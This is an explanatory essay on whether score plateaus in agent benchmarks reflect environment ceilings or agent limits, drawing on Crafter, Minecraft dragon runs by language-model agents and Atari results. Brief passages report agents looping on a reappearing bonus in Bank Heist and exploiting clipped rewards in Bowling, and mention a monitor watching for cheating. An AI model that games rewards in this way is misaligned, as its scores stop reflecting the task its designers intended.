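# Plateaus in open-ended environments: has the environment run out, or has the agent?

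## What a plateau can mean

Researchers test an AI agent by placing it in an environment and recording a score. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a trained neural network, a chess program, or a language model joined to a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and way of acting. The environment is what the agent acts on. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, divides the environment into dynamics and a reward function. The dynamics determine how the situation changes after each action and how much of it the agent can see. The reward function assigns a number to each change, and adding up those numbers gives a score. Many benchmarks instead publish a normalised score, where 0% is a chosen baseline and 100% is a reference such as a typical human's score, a record or an estimated maximum.

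Benchmark designers usually call an environment open-ended when the agent has to find its own way over many steps without a list of correct moves, as in Minecraft or a simulated shop. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more strictly, for a system whose products stay both novel and learnable to an observer. They are novel if an observer who stops learning today will always meet something later that is harder to predict than what came before, and learnable if studying more of the history improves the observer's predictions. A television showing random static is not open-ended in this sense, because an observer who has learnt the distribution of the noise has nothing more to learn.

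An environment that is open in the loose sense may not keep producing new behaviour in an agent. DeepMind's agent AdA trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, and the novelty of its behaviour began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to both the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's neural network.

### Causes of a plateau

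A plateau is a stretch in which more capable agents, or more time for the same agent, bring little or no gain in the measured score. The simplest cause is a hard cap on the score, such as a finite list of achievements or a counter that stops at 999,999. *Ceiling and Floor Effects* (Cohen, 1995), part of a textbook on experiments in AI, uses Mycin, an early medical program, to illustrate the problem. Judges gave Mycin and human experts each about 65% of the available marks. Either could have scored higher, so the tie was informative. If both had received 100%, nobody could have told whether one was better.

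When the payoff is flat, the agent could still play better and the score would reflect it, but the gain would be very small. A shopkeeper who already has good suppliers and sensible prices may earn only pennies more from another week of thought.

Chance can also hold scores down. In blackjack, a player who makes the best move every time still loses nearly half the hands, because the order of the cards decides the outcome. The boundary between luck and skill is not quite fixed, though, because a player who remembers which cards have been dealt can bet more when the remaining ones are favourable.

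An agent limit is a plateau caused by something the agents cannot do, such as planning far enough ahead, while higher scores are still possible. A budget limit is a plateau that occurs because the time, money, moves or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) run out first. It depends more on the budget the experimenter chose than on the agent's skill or the environment's content.

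Let V be the environment ceiling, the best average score that any agent could obtain under the given rules, budget and scoring, and let S(c) be the score of an agent with capability c. S(c) cannot exceed V. A flat S(c) shows only that the slope is near zero over the range of c that people have tried. The headroom, which is the distance from the best score so far to V, could still be zero or enormous. An unbounded score, one with no built-in maximum, does not guarantee headroom either, because an agent with a year and $500 can still earn only a limited amount.

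*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction for tests of language models. It calls a benchmark stagnant when the top models are statistically tied, and saturated when the tied models are also near the ceiling. According to the paper, the two are hard to tell apart in practice because reliable estimates of ceilings are rare. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap. On this index, 29 of 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation, meaning a value of at least 0.7, which corresponds to a gap below about 0.6 standard errors.

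That count deserves some caution because Akhtar and colleagues compute the error as if a test of 10,000 questions had only 100. They do this to stop very large tests from dominating, but it makes ties more common. They also use the best observed score in place of the ceiling. The index therefore measures how tightly the top scores cluster, and they can cluster far below V.

### Three agents scoring 78, 79 and 80

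Suppose three successive agents, each twice as capable as the one before, score 78, 79 and 80. At least three explanations fit.

The environment may cap the score at 80, perhaps because 20 of its 100 tasks have faulty graders. Akhtar and colleagues cite a real case, in which OpenAI found that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, had tests that rejected working solutions.

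The cap may instead be 100, and the last 20 points may require a skill that all three agents lack, such as keeping track of a plan over several hours. In that case, the agents have plateaued because they have already earned all the points that do not require that skill.

Or the score may have no cap, and each doubling of capability may add one point. The formula S(c) = 78 + log₂(c) gives exactly 78, 79 and 80 for c equal to 1, 2 and 4. A score of 90 would require an agent 4,096 times as capable as the first, and 100 would require one about four million times as capable. Here V is infinite, but the payoff is flat because a better agent gains little in practice.

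| Explanation | A fourth agent, twice as capable again | The third agent with the missing skill supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Cap at 100, one skill missing | 80, or a jump if it has the skill | Well above 80 |
| No cap, logarithmic returns | 81 | No such skill, so no jump |

A fourth agent that scores 81 rules out the cap at 80 and fits the logarithm. A score of 80 counts against the logarithm but fits both the cap and the missing skill. To distinguish between those two, an experimenter can read the failed tasks, check whether any person has solved them, or supply the skill through the harness, for instance by giving the agent a planning file that it must keep up to date. A score of 95 with the file would show that the missing skill caused the plateau. If the score stayed at 80, the cause would still be unclear, since the file might be a poor substitute for the skill.

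All of this assumes the differences are real. If each score is the percentage of correct answers on 100 independent questions, the standard error of the difference between 78 and 80 is nearly six points. Telling those scores apart at the usual 95% level would take about 3,200 questions per agent.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

Repeated failure never proves the claim that no agent can score above 80, because the claim covers every possible strategy, including those nobody has thought of, and a thousand failures sample only a tiny part of them. A single higher score is enough to refute the claim, provided that the score is sound. If chance affects the score, one lucky run is not enough, because V is an average. If the agent exploited a bug, the experimenter has to decide whether the bug belongs to the rules.

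If agents of very different designs all stop at the same score, a cap in the environment becomes more likely. But successive language models share much of their training data and many of their methods, so ten of them failing at the same point is much weaker evidence than ten independent failures. Cohen warns in *Experimental Methods for Artificial Intelligence* that it is far easier to fail to demonstrate an influence than to demonstrate one. A small or noisy experiment will find no improvement whether or not there is any. Akhtar and colleagues also note that benchmarks on which all the top models were stuck have begun to separate models again after a change of method, such as the arrival of models trained to reason at length.

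### Four tests

Four tests help tell the explanations apart: trying a stronger agent or a larger budget, changing what is measured, checking how far humans have gotten, and computing or proving a bound.

The most direct test is to try a stronger agent or a larger budget, and it works best when the experimenter changes one thing at a time. For AdA, the experimenter would first train a larger network on the same tasks, then the original network on richer tasks. If only the larger network brings new gains, the network was the constraint. If neither change helps alone but both together do, the network and the tasks each limited the gains from improving the other, as we would expect if the explanation by Hughes and colleagues is right.

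Changing the measure can make a plateau disappear without any change in the agent. *Domain-Specific Evaluation of Exergame Metrics Among Older Adults With Mild Neurocognitive Disorder* (2025) reports that human players' scores in exercise games levelled off, and in some games fell. When the researchers looked at each difficulty level separately, they found that the tasks had become harder and the scoring had not properly rewarded this.

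Whether progress appears to plateau also depends on the units used to measure it. An agent that goes from 99% to 99.9% reliability per step gains less than one percentage point. But if errors are independent, the number of steps it can take with a 90% chance of making no mistake rises from about 10 to about 105.

The human frontier is the best result people have achieved. If one person has scored far above the best agent under the same rules and budget, the plateau reflects a limit of the agents. If the best people and the best agents are level, the cause of the plateau is much less clear, because people get stuck too. Psychologists have argued about this for more than a century. *Plateaus and Asymptotes* (Gray, 2017) treats plateaus as spurious limits and asymptotes as real ones. The newsletter *Performance Science Digest #3* applies the distinction to sport. High jumpers were on a plateau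 before they learnt to go over the bar backwards, whereas a 100-metre sprint in under eight seconds lies beyond a physical limit. *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (Gray and Lindstedt, 2017) reanalyses two classic studies of individual performance and finds plateaus and dips that ended in leaps. For video games, another yardstick is the tool-assisted speedrun, a run built frame by frame with software aids, which shows what the game permits to a player with perfect reflexes.

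Only a computed or proved bound can establish a ceiling. Computers have established ceilings for chess positions with few pieces. Cohen gives an example from Phoenix, a simulator of forest fires. The old planner took about 20 hours to contain a fire, and a new scheduling algorithm saved only 30 minutes. But noticing the fire took 2 hours, choosing a plan 1 hour, driving the bulldozer out 4 hours, and cutting two segments of fireline 12 hours. None of these steps involves scheduling, so no scheduler could get below 19 hours. The new one had therefore achieved half of the possible saving. The bound holds only while everything else stays fixed. A planner that could contain the same fire with one segment of fireline would save six hours.

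Estimated ceilings are less reliable than computed ones. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, found that a rule using a single attribute, such as the smell of a mushroom, was as accurate on most datasets as the rules most machine learning systems produced. In one comparison reported in the teaching notes *Ceiling Effects*, the simple rule averaged 83.8% accuracy and a far more complex program called C4 averaged 85.9%, against an estimated maximum of 87.4%.

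In *Bounding Performance*, Cohen offers two explanations. Perhaps these datasets are typical of the world's classification tasks, and more sophisticated programs gain only two or three points. Or the better programs may have reached the ceiling of these datasets, and the gap will widen on harder ones. A third possibility is that a later program might do better on the same datasets. The 87.4% comes from taking the better of the two programs' scores on each dataset, so it measures what two programs from that period could do. Treating it as a ceiling assumes that no program could beat it, which is the question at issue.

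### The dispute over returns to intelligence

If agents stop gaining because their environments are nearly exhausted, far more capable AI may have only a modest advantage in activities of that kind. If the agents themselves are the limit, the next generation may do much better. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, has long been sceptical that AI could improve itself explosively. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, answered his essay on the subject in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

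In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". It turns experience into general models, and there is a limit to how efficiently any system can do that. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, and says that past some point the ball is round enough. He grants that smart individuals have not reached the bound and that machines have more speed and memory, but thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools. Smith also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose argument is similar to the blackjack one. They argue that many real tasks contain irreducible error and that trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform such people at forecasting elections.

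Kording and Marinescu (2025), in the Brookings working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, give another explanation for saturation. They assume that output requires both physical production P and intelligence I, as cooking requires both a kitchen and a recipe. A simple function of this type is Y = 2PI/(P + I). With P fixed at 1, raising I from 1 to 10 increases output from 1 to 1.82, raising it to 100 gives 1.98, and output never reaches 2 however large I becomes. If intelligence can replace physical inputs, this limit disappears.

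The result therefore depends on how well one can substitute for the other, and on P staying fixed while I grows. In support, Kording and Marinescu cite research finding that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful. That evidence covers only the range of human capability, so it shows a flat stretch of S(c) but not what happens at higher capability.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the blogger Alex Towell accepts that people may be close to optimal at learning from few examples, but argues that any such optimum is relative to a class of problems. His example is AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on thousands of interactions at once, and a person cannot consider them together, even with notebooks and databases.

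Genewein and colleagues also expect much room above human level, and think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near it, at least where many systems work together, because software can run faster, copy itself exactly and share what it has learnt, and these advantages grow with computing power. Their argument is mainly about how large c can become, while Kording and Marinescu's is about how much S(c) rises once c is large. Both could be right, because agents might become vastly more capable and still earn little more in a particular line of business. A discussion of *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* on the forum LessWrong makes the related point that progress on any single task may follow an S-curve and flatten out. The effect of a more capable system then depends largely on how many new tasks it can do.

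Genewein and colleagues do not expect unlimited powers either. They list constraints from physics, the pace of real-world experiments, incomplete observation, computational complexity and logic, but say it is hard to tell from such a list whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. Their theoretical upper bound on intelligence, an idealised agent called AIXI, is no more help with a particular V. Nobody can compute AIXI, and its guarantee concerns average reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Finding out how much room for improvement is left in a given game or business therefore requires studying it directly.

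## Crafter and Minecraft: achievement lists and tech trees that end

Crafter is a small survival game for AI research, and its score cannot exceed 100. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) adapted the main ideas of Minecraft, the 3D game in which players dig, build and fight in a world of blocks, to a flat world of 64 by 64 cells with a new random map for every game. The agent sees a small picture of its surroundings and chooses among 17 actions. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid monsters, and the game ends when its health runs out or after 10,000 steps.

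### Crafter's 22 achievements

Crafter has 22 achievements, such as drinking water, defeating a zombie and waking up safely after sleeping. Some are independent, and others form a chain. For example, a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, and making one takes wood, coal and iron, with a table and a furnace nearby. Building the furnace takes stone, and collecting stone takes a wooden pickaxe, which the player makes at the table.

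An agent earns one point of reward the first time it unlocks each achievement in a game, and gains or loses a tenth of a point with each change in its health. The best possible reward is 22. The Crafter score is a different number. If s_i is the percentage of games in which the agent unlocks achievement i, and N is 22, then

S = exp((1/N) Σ ln(1 + s_i)) − 1.

This is a geometric mean of the success rates, adjusted by 1 so that a single zero does not wipe out the whole score.

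Suppose the list had only two achievements, collecting wood and collecting a diamond. The formula would then be √((1 + s₁)(1 + s₂)) − 1. An agent that collects wood in 90% of games and never collects a diamond scores √(91 × 1) − 1, or 8.5. If it improves to 95% on wood, it scores 8.8. If it instead collects a diamond in 1% of games, it scores √(91 × 2) − 1, or 12.5. An ordinary average would favour the improvement on wood, at 47.5 against 45.5. Hafner chose the formula because researchers learn more about an agent from a first diamond than from slightly more reliable wood-gathering. No success rate can go above 100%, so the maximum score is √(101 × 101) − 1, or 100, and it is also 100 with all 22 achievements.

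One missing skill can make an agent plateau well below that cap. An agent that unlocks 21 achievements in every game but never collects a diamond scores 80.9. Four achievements depend on iron: collecting it, making the two iron tools, and collecting the diamond. An agent that never learns to get iron cannot score above 42.6, even if it unlocks the other 18 achievements in every game.

Hafner recorded 100 games by five human experts, who had read the instructions and practised for several hours. He compared their results with those of several learning programs.

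| Player | Crafter score | Average reward per game |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5 | 14.3 |
| DreamerV2 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| PPO | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Rainbow | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 1.6 | 2.1 |

DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game and plans with it, got about a fifth of the experts' score but nearly two-thirds of their reward. Rainbow earned more reward than PPO but had a lower score. None of the programs learned to use iron, so they could not have matched the experts' score of 50.5 however well they did everything else.

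On average, the experts fell far short of the cap. They found a diamond in 12% of games and ate a plant they had grown in 8%. But they unlocked all 22 achievements in five of the 100 games, which proves that a player can complete the list. The best games are therefore a better guide to the cap here than the average expert's performance.

The comparison also puts the programs at a disadvantage. Hafner gave each one a million steps and counted every game from the start of training, when a program plays almost at random, but did not count the experts' practice games. A program that failed at everything in the first half of its games and then played perfectly would score 50, about the same as the experts. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the game cannot reach 100, although one that starts with some might come close.

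Hafner kept the budget small so that the benchmark would compare algorithms rather than computing power. When he trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, it occasionally made iron tools. It also dug tunnels, bridged lakes, walled itself in at night and grew plantations that it defended against monsters. Most of this had little direct effect on the reward, because a second harvest in the same game earns no achievement.

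Craftax, which Matthews and colleagues released in 2024, gives stronger evidence that the training budget mattered. It includes a much faster version of Crafter, in which PPO trained for a billion steps and earned about 90% of the maximum reward. In 2021, PPO had earned 19% and human experts 65%. The comparison is not exact, because the newer version can also give an agent the map as symbols instead of pixels. Still, PPO is an old and fairly simple algorithm, and its plateau seems to have been caused mostly by the limited training budget.

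Hafner expected that Crafter might eventually need new enemies, items and achievements. Craftax's main version adds all of these, along with underground floors inspired by the dungeon game NetHack. The achievement list is longer as a result, but it is still finite.

### From diamonds to the dragon

In 2021, Hafner thought Minecraft itself was too complex for existing methods and that it was unclear how to score an agent in it. Researchers have mostly settled on scoring agents by their progress through a technology tree, a set of items and actions in which later ones require earlier ones. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a typical one with 24 milestones. The first ten run from a log through wooden, stone and iron pickaxes to a diamond. The other 14 take the player through the Nether, a fiery underworld, to the End, where the last milestone is killing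 the Ender Dragon.

For several years the diamond was the usual target. Voyager, an agent from 2023, used a language model to write programs that controlled the player, and saved the useful ones in a library of skills. According to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), the long-run results of Voyager and similar agents centred on goals such as diamond tools.

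Dreamer, a later relative of the Crafter program, learned by trial and error to find diamonds in Minecraft. Scientific American reported that it needed about nine days of continuous play to find at least one, while expert players take 20 to 30 minutes. The nine days include learning the game, which the experts had already done. In the same article, the computer scientist Jeff Clune named the game's dragon as an even bigger target.

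Agents in those years clustered around the diamond milestone, with more than half of the list still ahead of them. Minecraft itself was not the limit, since ordinary players had been killing the dragon for more than a decade. Agents also clustered there partly because researchers had chosen the diamond as their goal.

### The Gemini 4 run

In October 2026, Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that four agents, all running Gemini 4 Argon, had killed the dragon. The agents started in a random world on Easy difficulty with a one-paragraph objective and their general instructions. They received no route, no list of intermediate goals and no ready-made skills. Each agent controlled one player by writing programs with Mineflayer, an open-source library that lets code move a player, dig, craft and fight. They coordinated through the game's chat and shared notes.

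The agents divided the work among themselves without being assigned roles. They also passed on what they had learned and collected the items that teammates dropped when they died. They wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error, and they died 605 times. The dragon died after 27 hours and 14 minutes. A fifth agent watched for cheating and the researchers checked a sample of the logs by hand, but neither check found any.

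To reach the Ender Dragon, players enter the Nether through a portal and look for a fortress, where they kill creatures called blazes for their rods. They turn the rods into powder and combine it with ender pearls to make Eyes of Ender, which lead to an underground stronghold and open the portal to the End. The dragon is there, and ten crystals on tall pillars heal it.

| Milestone | Time since the start | Time since the previous milestone |
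|---|---|---|
| Stone tools | 0 h 06 min | 0 h 06 min |
| Iron tools and bucket | 0 h 14 min | 0 h 08 min |
| Flint and steel | 1 h 04 min | 0 h 50 min |
| Nether portal | 1 h 42 min | 0 h 38 min |
| Fortress | 2 h 57 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Ender pearls | 3 h 06 min | 0 h 09 min |
| Blaze rods | 4 h 17 min | 1 h 11 min |
| Eyes of Ender | 10 h 43 min | 6 h 26 min |
| Stronghold | 13 h 17 min | 2 h 34 min |
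| The End | 13 h 33 min | 0 h 16 min |
| All ten crystals destroyed | 26 h 34 min | 13 h 01 min |
| Dragon killed | 27 h 14 min | 0 h 40 min |

Two of these twelve stages took 71% of the time. The team had found both ingredients for the Eyes of Ender by 4 h 17 min, but took more than six hours to reach the next milestone. The crystals took another thirteen hours. Someone who checked at hours 12 and 25 would have seen only two new milestones, the stronghold and the End, and might have concluded that the team was close to its limit. The last two milestones came within the next two and a quarter hours.

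Faldor and colleagues list several reasons to interpret the result cautiously. Mineflayer gives an agent the exact positions of nearby blocks and creatures, including blocks behind solid rock, and even the dragon's internal state. Its pathfinding plugin plans routes that a human player has to work out by eye. The run was played on Easy, where monsters do less damage than on Normal or Hard and hunger cannot kill. The model's training data also included a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer, so the run does not test how well it can learn an unfamiliar game. Six server restarts interrupted play.

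They also report only one run, the first they launched. One success isn't enough to estimate the success rate, since even a set-up that works one time in five could succeed on its first run. But it proves that agents of this kind can reach the end of the list.

Two community projects had reported dragon kills a few weeks earlier. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent played on Normal difficulty with 37 high-level Minecraft tools. In the other, one model planned and a second chose the actions. They played a fixed world known from speedruns, on Peaceful difficulty, which removes most hostile monsters. Faldor and colleagues claim only the first dragon kill by a team without a pre-selected world or extra game-specific tools.

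### Hours of potatoes

A month before the Gemini report, the testing company Vals AI published a much less successful run, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played through ordinary computer control, without a library like Mineflayer. Astra got further than any earlier system in this 141-hour test, according to *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). It then put its most valuable items in a chest. A creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest and the bed where Astra would reappear after dying. Astra later discovered the loss and spent several hours only growing potatoes.

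Tom's Hardware attributed this to a very human loss of motivation. The episode shows only that an agent that had been advancing switched to a safe routine and stayed with it. The stall may also have been temporary, since Takenaka (2026), in the Japanese games site AUTOMATON, describes the Vals AI post as a progress report.

The environment had not run out. An explosion destroys items, but the world still has trees, iron and monsters, so a player who has lost everything can start again. Tom's Hardware likens the loss to a reset to zero, which is where every player begins. The Gemini team went from nothing to iron tools in 14 minutes and to a Nether portal in under two hours. That team had four players and a better interface, so Astra could not be expected to match its pace. But Astra had shown that it could get valuable late-game items, because it had already collected them once in the same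 world with the same controls. If the first climb had taken most of the 141 hours, the remaining time might have been too short for a second, and the final result would have been partly due to the time limit. That would still not explain why the agent grew potatoes instead of starting to rebuild.

The interface may have contributed. A player looking at a screen sees only what is in front of the character, whereas a Mineflayer program can check the position of every nearby creature several times a second, which would make it easier to notice a creeper behind the house. Even with this better information, the Gemini agents each died about once every 11 minutes, and the team succeeded because it could recover from those deaths. Astra had no teammates to fetch its things or carry on with the plan.

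The other possible influence is memory. In a run of several days, a language model cannot keep everything in its context, so the harness determines which earlier reasoning it can still use. This can greatly change the same model's results. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that OpenAI had built, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. OpenAI's harness preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, and it cost $19,000 to run, compared with $26,000 for the standard one. According to slides for *Lmgame Bench*, a set of tests based on video games, a gaming harness improved results in every game. If Astra lost track of its larger plan after the explosion, a better record of that plan might have helped it resume work.

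We can't tell from these two runs how much the interface mattered, because the model, the number of players and the form of memory also differed. The two community projects help a little. The Claude Opus 5 run shows that one agent can be enough, given suitable tools. The other project's code repository has "Astra" in its name, so its planner was probably the same GPT-6 Astra. If so, the model that stalled in one set-up killed the dragon in another within weeks. But that project also used a fixed world and Peaceful difficulty, which removes most monsters, so no creeper could have blown up the chest. A cleaner experiment would give Astra the Mineflayer library in the Vals AI world and change nothing else.

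### What is left after the dragon

The Gemini team has now completed the milestone list, matching the best human player, and the list cannot record a better performance. The same thing happens in Cohen's example, where a medical program and human experts all get full marks.

Faldor and colleagues put the human record in a random world at under seven minutes, and the median player's time at 45 hours. The Gemini team took about 27 hours, more than 230 times as long as the record holder. That is about 60% of the median player's time, but the team had four players working at once, for a total of 109 player-hours.

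Neither human figure is a natural comparison for a single first attempt. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, play many times and abandon worlds that start badly, so a record reflects luck and selection as well as skill. The median player may have spent hours on things other than finishing the game, such as building a house. Still, even one record shows that nearly all of the Gemini team's 27 hours were avoidable in a favourable world. The best possible average over all random worlds must be longer than the best possible time in a lucky one, because the fortress or the stronghold is far away in some worlds.

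Some of the time saved would come from better plans. The fastest players usually leave the crystals standing and kill the dragon with beds, which explode in the End, while the Gemini team spent 13 hours on the crystals. Faster hardware would also save time, even if the agent made the same decisions, because the game keeps running while a language model writes its next program. To measure the quality of play alone, an experimenter could pause the game while the model generates its output and count only in-game time.

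The 605 deaths are harder to interpret. They suggest that the agents fought badly, since a careful human player can kill the dragon without dying, but they also partly reflect the rules. On this setting, a dead player reappears and a teammate can pick up the dropped items, so an agent that wants to finish quickly has little reason to be careful. Minecraft's Hardcore mode, which gives each player one life, would test caution more directly. Death counts also have a limit as a measure of progress, because no agent can improve on zero.

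Raising the difficulty setting would show whether an agent can cope with stronger monsters, although difficulty also has a maximum. The three dragon kills so far were on Peaceful, Easy and Normal, but they cannot be used to rank the agents, because the agent on Normal had 37 purpose-built tools. Running the same agent and tools repeatedly on each setting would give a success rate for each, like Crafter's, and would also address the doubt about relying on a single run.

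All these substitutes measure how well an agent does something it can already do. A drop from 27 hours to one hour would be progress and would probably require better planning and fighting. But it would not show whether the agent can do anything in Minecraft outside the route to the dragon.

*MCU* (2023) collects 3,452 basic tasks in Minecraft, from combat and trading to animal care, and combines them into new ones. Pairs alone would give nearly six million combinations, so an agent would not run out of tasks. But the tasks might stop getting harder if doing two familiar things in a row takes little more skill than doing one.

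Automatic task lists also include some impossible tasks. *MCU* gives the example of mining a diamond with a wooden pickaxe, which Minecraft's rules do not allow. Its second example of an intractable task, designing and building a transport system for a city, comes from an older benchmark and is allowed by the rules but extremely hard even for people. An agent that fails at both tasks scores zero on each, so someone needs to know the rules to tell that the first failure reflects an environment ceiling and the second an agent limit.

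## Atari and NetHack: average players and best players as yardsticks

In Minecraft, the Gemini team looked slow compared with the record holder but fairly quick compared with the median player. Judgments of Atari agents also depended on which human they were compared with. For years, researchers called an agent superhuman if it beat one professional games tester, who in a typical game had scored only about 2% of the world record.

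### One tester's scores

The Atari 2600 is a home console from the late 1970s. The Arcade Learning Environment, which dates from 2013, lets a program play dozens of its games by reading the screen and choosing among 18 actions. Researchers usually test on a set of 57. The scores are hard to compare, since Pong runs from −21 to 21 and Chopper Command from 0 to 999,900. Most papers therefore use the human-normalised score:

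(agent − random) / (human − random) × 100%

Here "random" is the average score of a program that picks actions at random. The human figure comes from DeepMind's 2015 work on DQN, a neural network that learned to play many of the games from the screen alone. *CALE* (2024), which describes a newer version of the environment, points out that this figure is the average score of a single human expert. That expert was the tester, who had practised each game for about two hours and then played for at most five minutes at a time. Researchers still use the same numbers. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) takes them as fixed references for 26 games.

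By 2019 the best agents beat the tester on 51 or 52 of the 57 games and often learned almost nothing in the others. Some of those others give no points until the player has made hundreds of correct moves. Skiing adds five seconds for each missed gate but shows the result only at the bottom of the hill, so an agent has to work out which of its many earlier moves added to its time.

Agent57 (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first agent to beat the tester on all 57 games. It learns 32 ways of playing at once, ranging from seeking out unfamiliar situations to pursuing only points, and a controller learns which works best in each game. Agent57 passed the tester on 51 games within 5 billion frames. The last was Skiing, which took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play.

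An average would not have shown this achievement. MuZero, an earlier agent that plans ahead with a learned model, had a higher median score than Agent57 (2,382% against 1,933%) but did no better than random play in the game Venture. Badia and colleagues therefore also reported a capped score, which counts any score above the tester's as 100%. Agent57 averaged exactly 100% on this measure, so no later agent can beat it there. They still considered Atari unfinished, noting that all agents were far from optimal play in some games.

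Skiing leaves little room to improve on the human tester's score of −4,337. Random play scored −17,098, and Badia and colleagues give −3,272 as the optimal score, which is only 108% on the human-normalised scale. But another study's table lists −3,272 as the world record, converted from a record time. If the "optimal" figure comes from that record, it is the best result anyone has achieved, and the true maximum could be a little higher.

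### World records

That table is from Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde's *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), which appeared the year before Agent57. They collected world records for 58 games from Twin Galaxies, a website that tracks video game records. On the tester's scale, the median record was about 4,400%, while Rainbow, then a leading agent, had a median of about 200%. They then replaced the tester's score in the formula with the record, so that 100% meant matching the best known human score. Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games.

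In Ms. Pac-Man, random play earns 307 points, the human tester averaged 6,952 and the record is 290,090. Agent57 scored 63,994, which gives it a human-normalised score of (63,994 − 307) / (6,952 − 307), or about 959%. If the record replaces the tester's average, the score falls to (63,994 − 307) / (290,090 − 307), or 22%. The agents' raw scores in the table come from *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021).

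| Ms. Pac-Man player | Raw score | Tester = 100% | Record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 5,380 | 76% | 1.8% |
| Tester | 6,952 | 100% | 2.3% |
| Agent57 | 63,994 | 959% | 22% |
| MuZero | 243,401 | 3,659% | 84% |
| World record | 290,090 | 4,361% | 100% |

Someone who saw only the 959% might think that Agent57 had exhausted the game. MuZero had already scored nearly four times as much.

### Time limits, counters and loops

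Most researchers stop each game after 30 minutes, and some after five, but many human records took hours. In an easy game such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score depends mainly on how long the experimenter lets it play. Toromanoff and colleagues scored the same agents, including Rainbow-IQN (their own improvement on Rainbow), under three time limits.

| Time allowed per game | Rainbow, median | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean | Records beaten by Rainbow-IQN |
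|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| No limit | 2.83% | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

All percentages are relative to the records. Removing the time limit raised the mean by about half, because the agent could now play indefinitely in a few games, but it hardly changed the median. The time limit had held scores down in those few games, but in a typical game the agents were far below the record for some other reason.

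"No limit" meant 100 hours in practice, and a game also ended after five minutes without any points. Fan prefers to keep the 30-minute limit because an agent can loop forever in games such as Kangaroo and because a limit rewards fast scoring. The five-minute rule only partly prevents looping, since it stops an agent that earns nothing but not one that keeps collecting the same small bonus.

Some score counters also have a limit. When the score in Asterix passes a million, the emulator subtracts a million. An agent that plays almost perfectly can therefore end on any number between zero and a million, and a weaker agent may finish with a higher score. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same fault in Defender and Video Pinball. The Video Pinball record is 89,218,328, and four agents of different designs in Fan's tables scored between 965,000 and 993,000. The counter probably kept their scores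 below a million, which makes them look 99% short of the best human when measured against the record. Nobody can tell from these scores which of the four plays best.

Bank Heist is a better example of an agent limit. In Toromanoff and colleagues' experiments, the agent discovered that a bonus reappeared whenever it changed level, and it collected that bonus repeatedly until time ran out. The human record is 82,058, and Agent57 scored 23,072. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that a later agent, MEME, averaged 87,793, although its scores varied by more than that average. In Fan's tables, however, five agents with quite different designs finished close together: DreamerV2 with 1,043 points, IMPALA with 1,223, MuZero with 1,279, Rainbow with 1,358 and GDI-H³ with 1,380. From those five scores alone, a ceiling near 1,400 would have been a reasonable guess.

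An agent's training can also hold it back. Many agents of that period learned from clipped rewards, which count any gain as one point. In Bowling, such an agent earns more reward by knocking pins down one at a time than by bowling strikes. Rainbow scored 30, barely above random play. Agent57 rescales large rewards instead of clipping them, as Toromanoff and colleagues had recommended, and scored 252 out of 300.

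### Later agents against the records

In 2021, Fan counted at least 35 games, out of 57, where no leading agent had beaten the record. Yet two agents averaged more than 100% of the records, Agent57 with 126% and GDI-H³ with 154%, because a few of their scores were far above the record. GDI-H³ scored 620,780 points in James Bond, where the record is 45,550, and that game alone added about 24 percentage points to its average.

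Two years later, *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) presented LBC, an agent that mixes several learned ways of playing. It beat 24 records using a billion frames, about a hundredth of what Agent57 had needed. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that still no agent averaged even 80% of the records. LBC averaged 76.67% on a version of the scale that caps each game at 200%. Even with the cap, the average somewhat overstates the agent's performance, because a score of twice the record in one game makes up for a zero in another.

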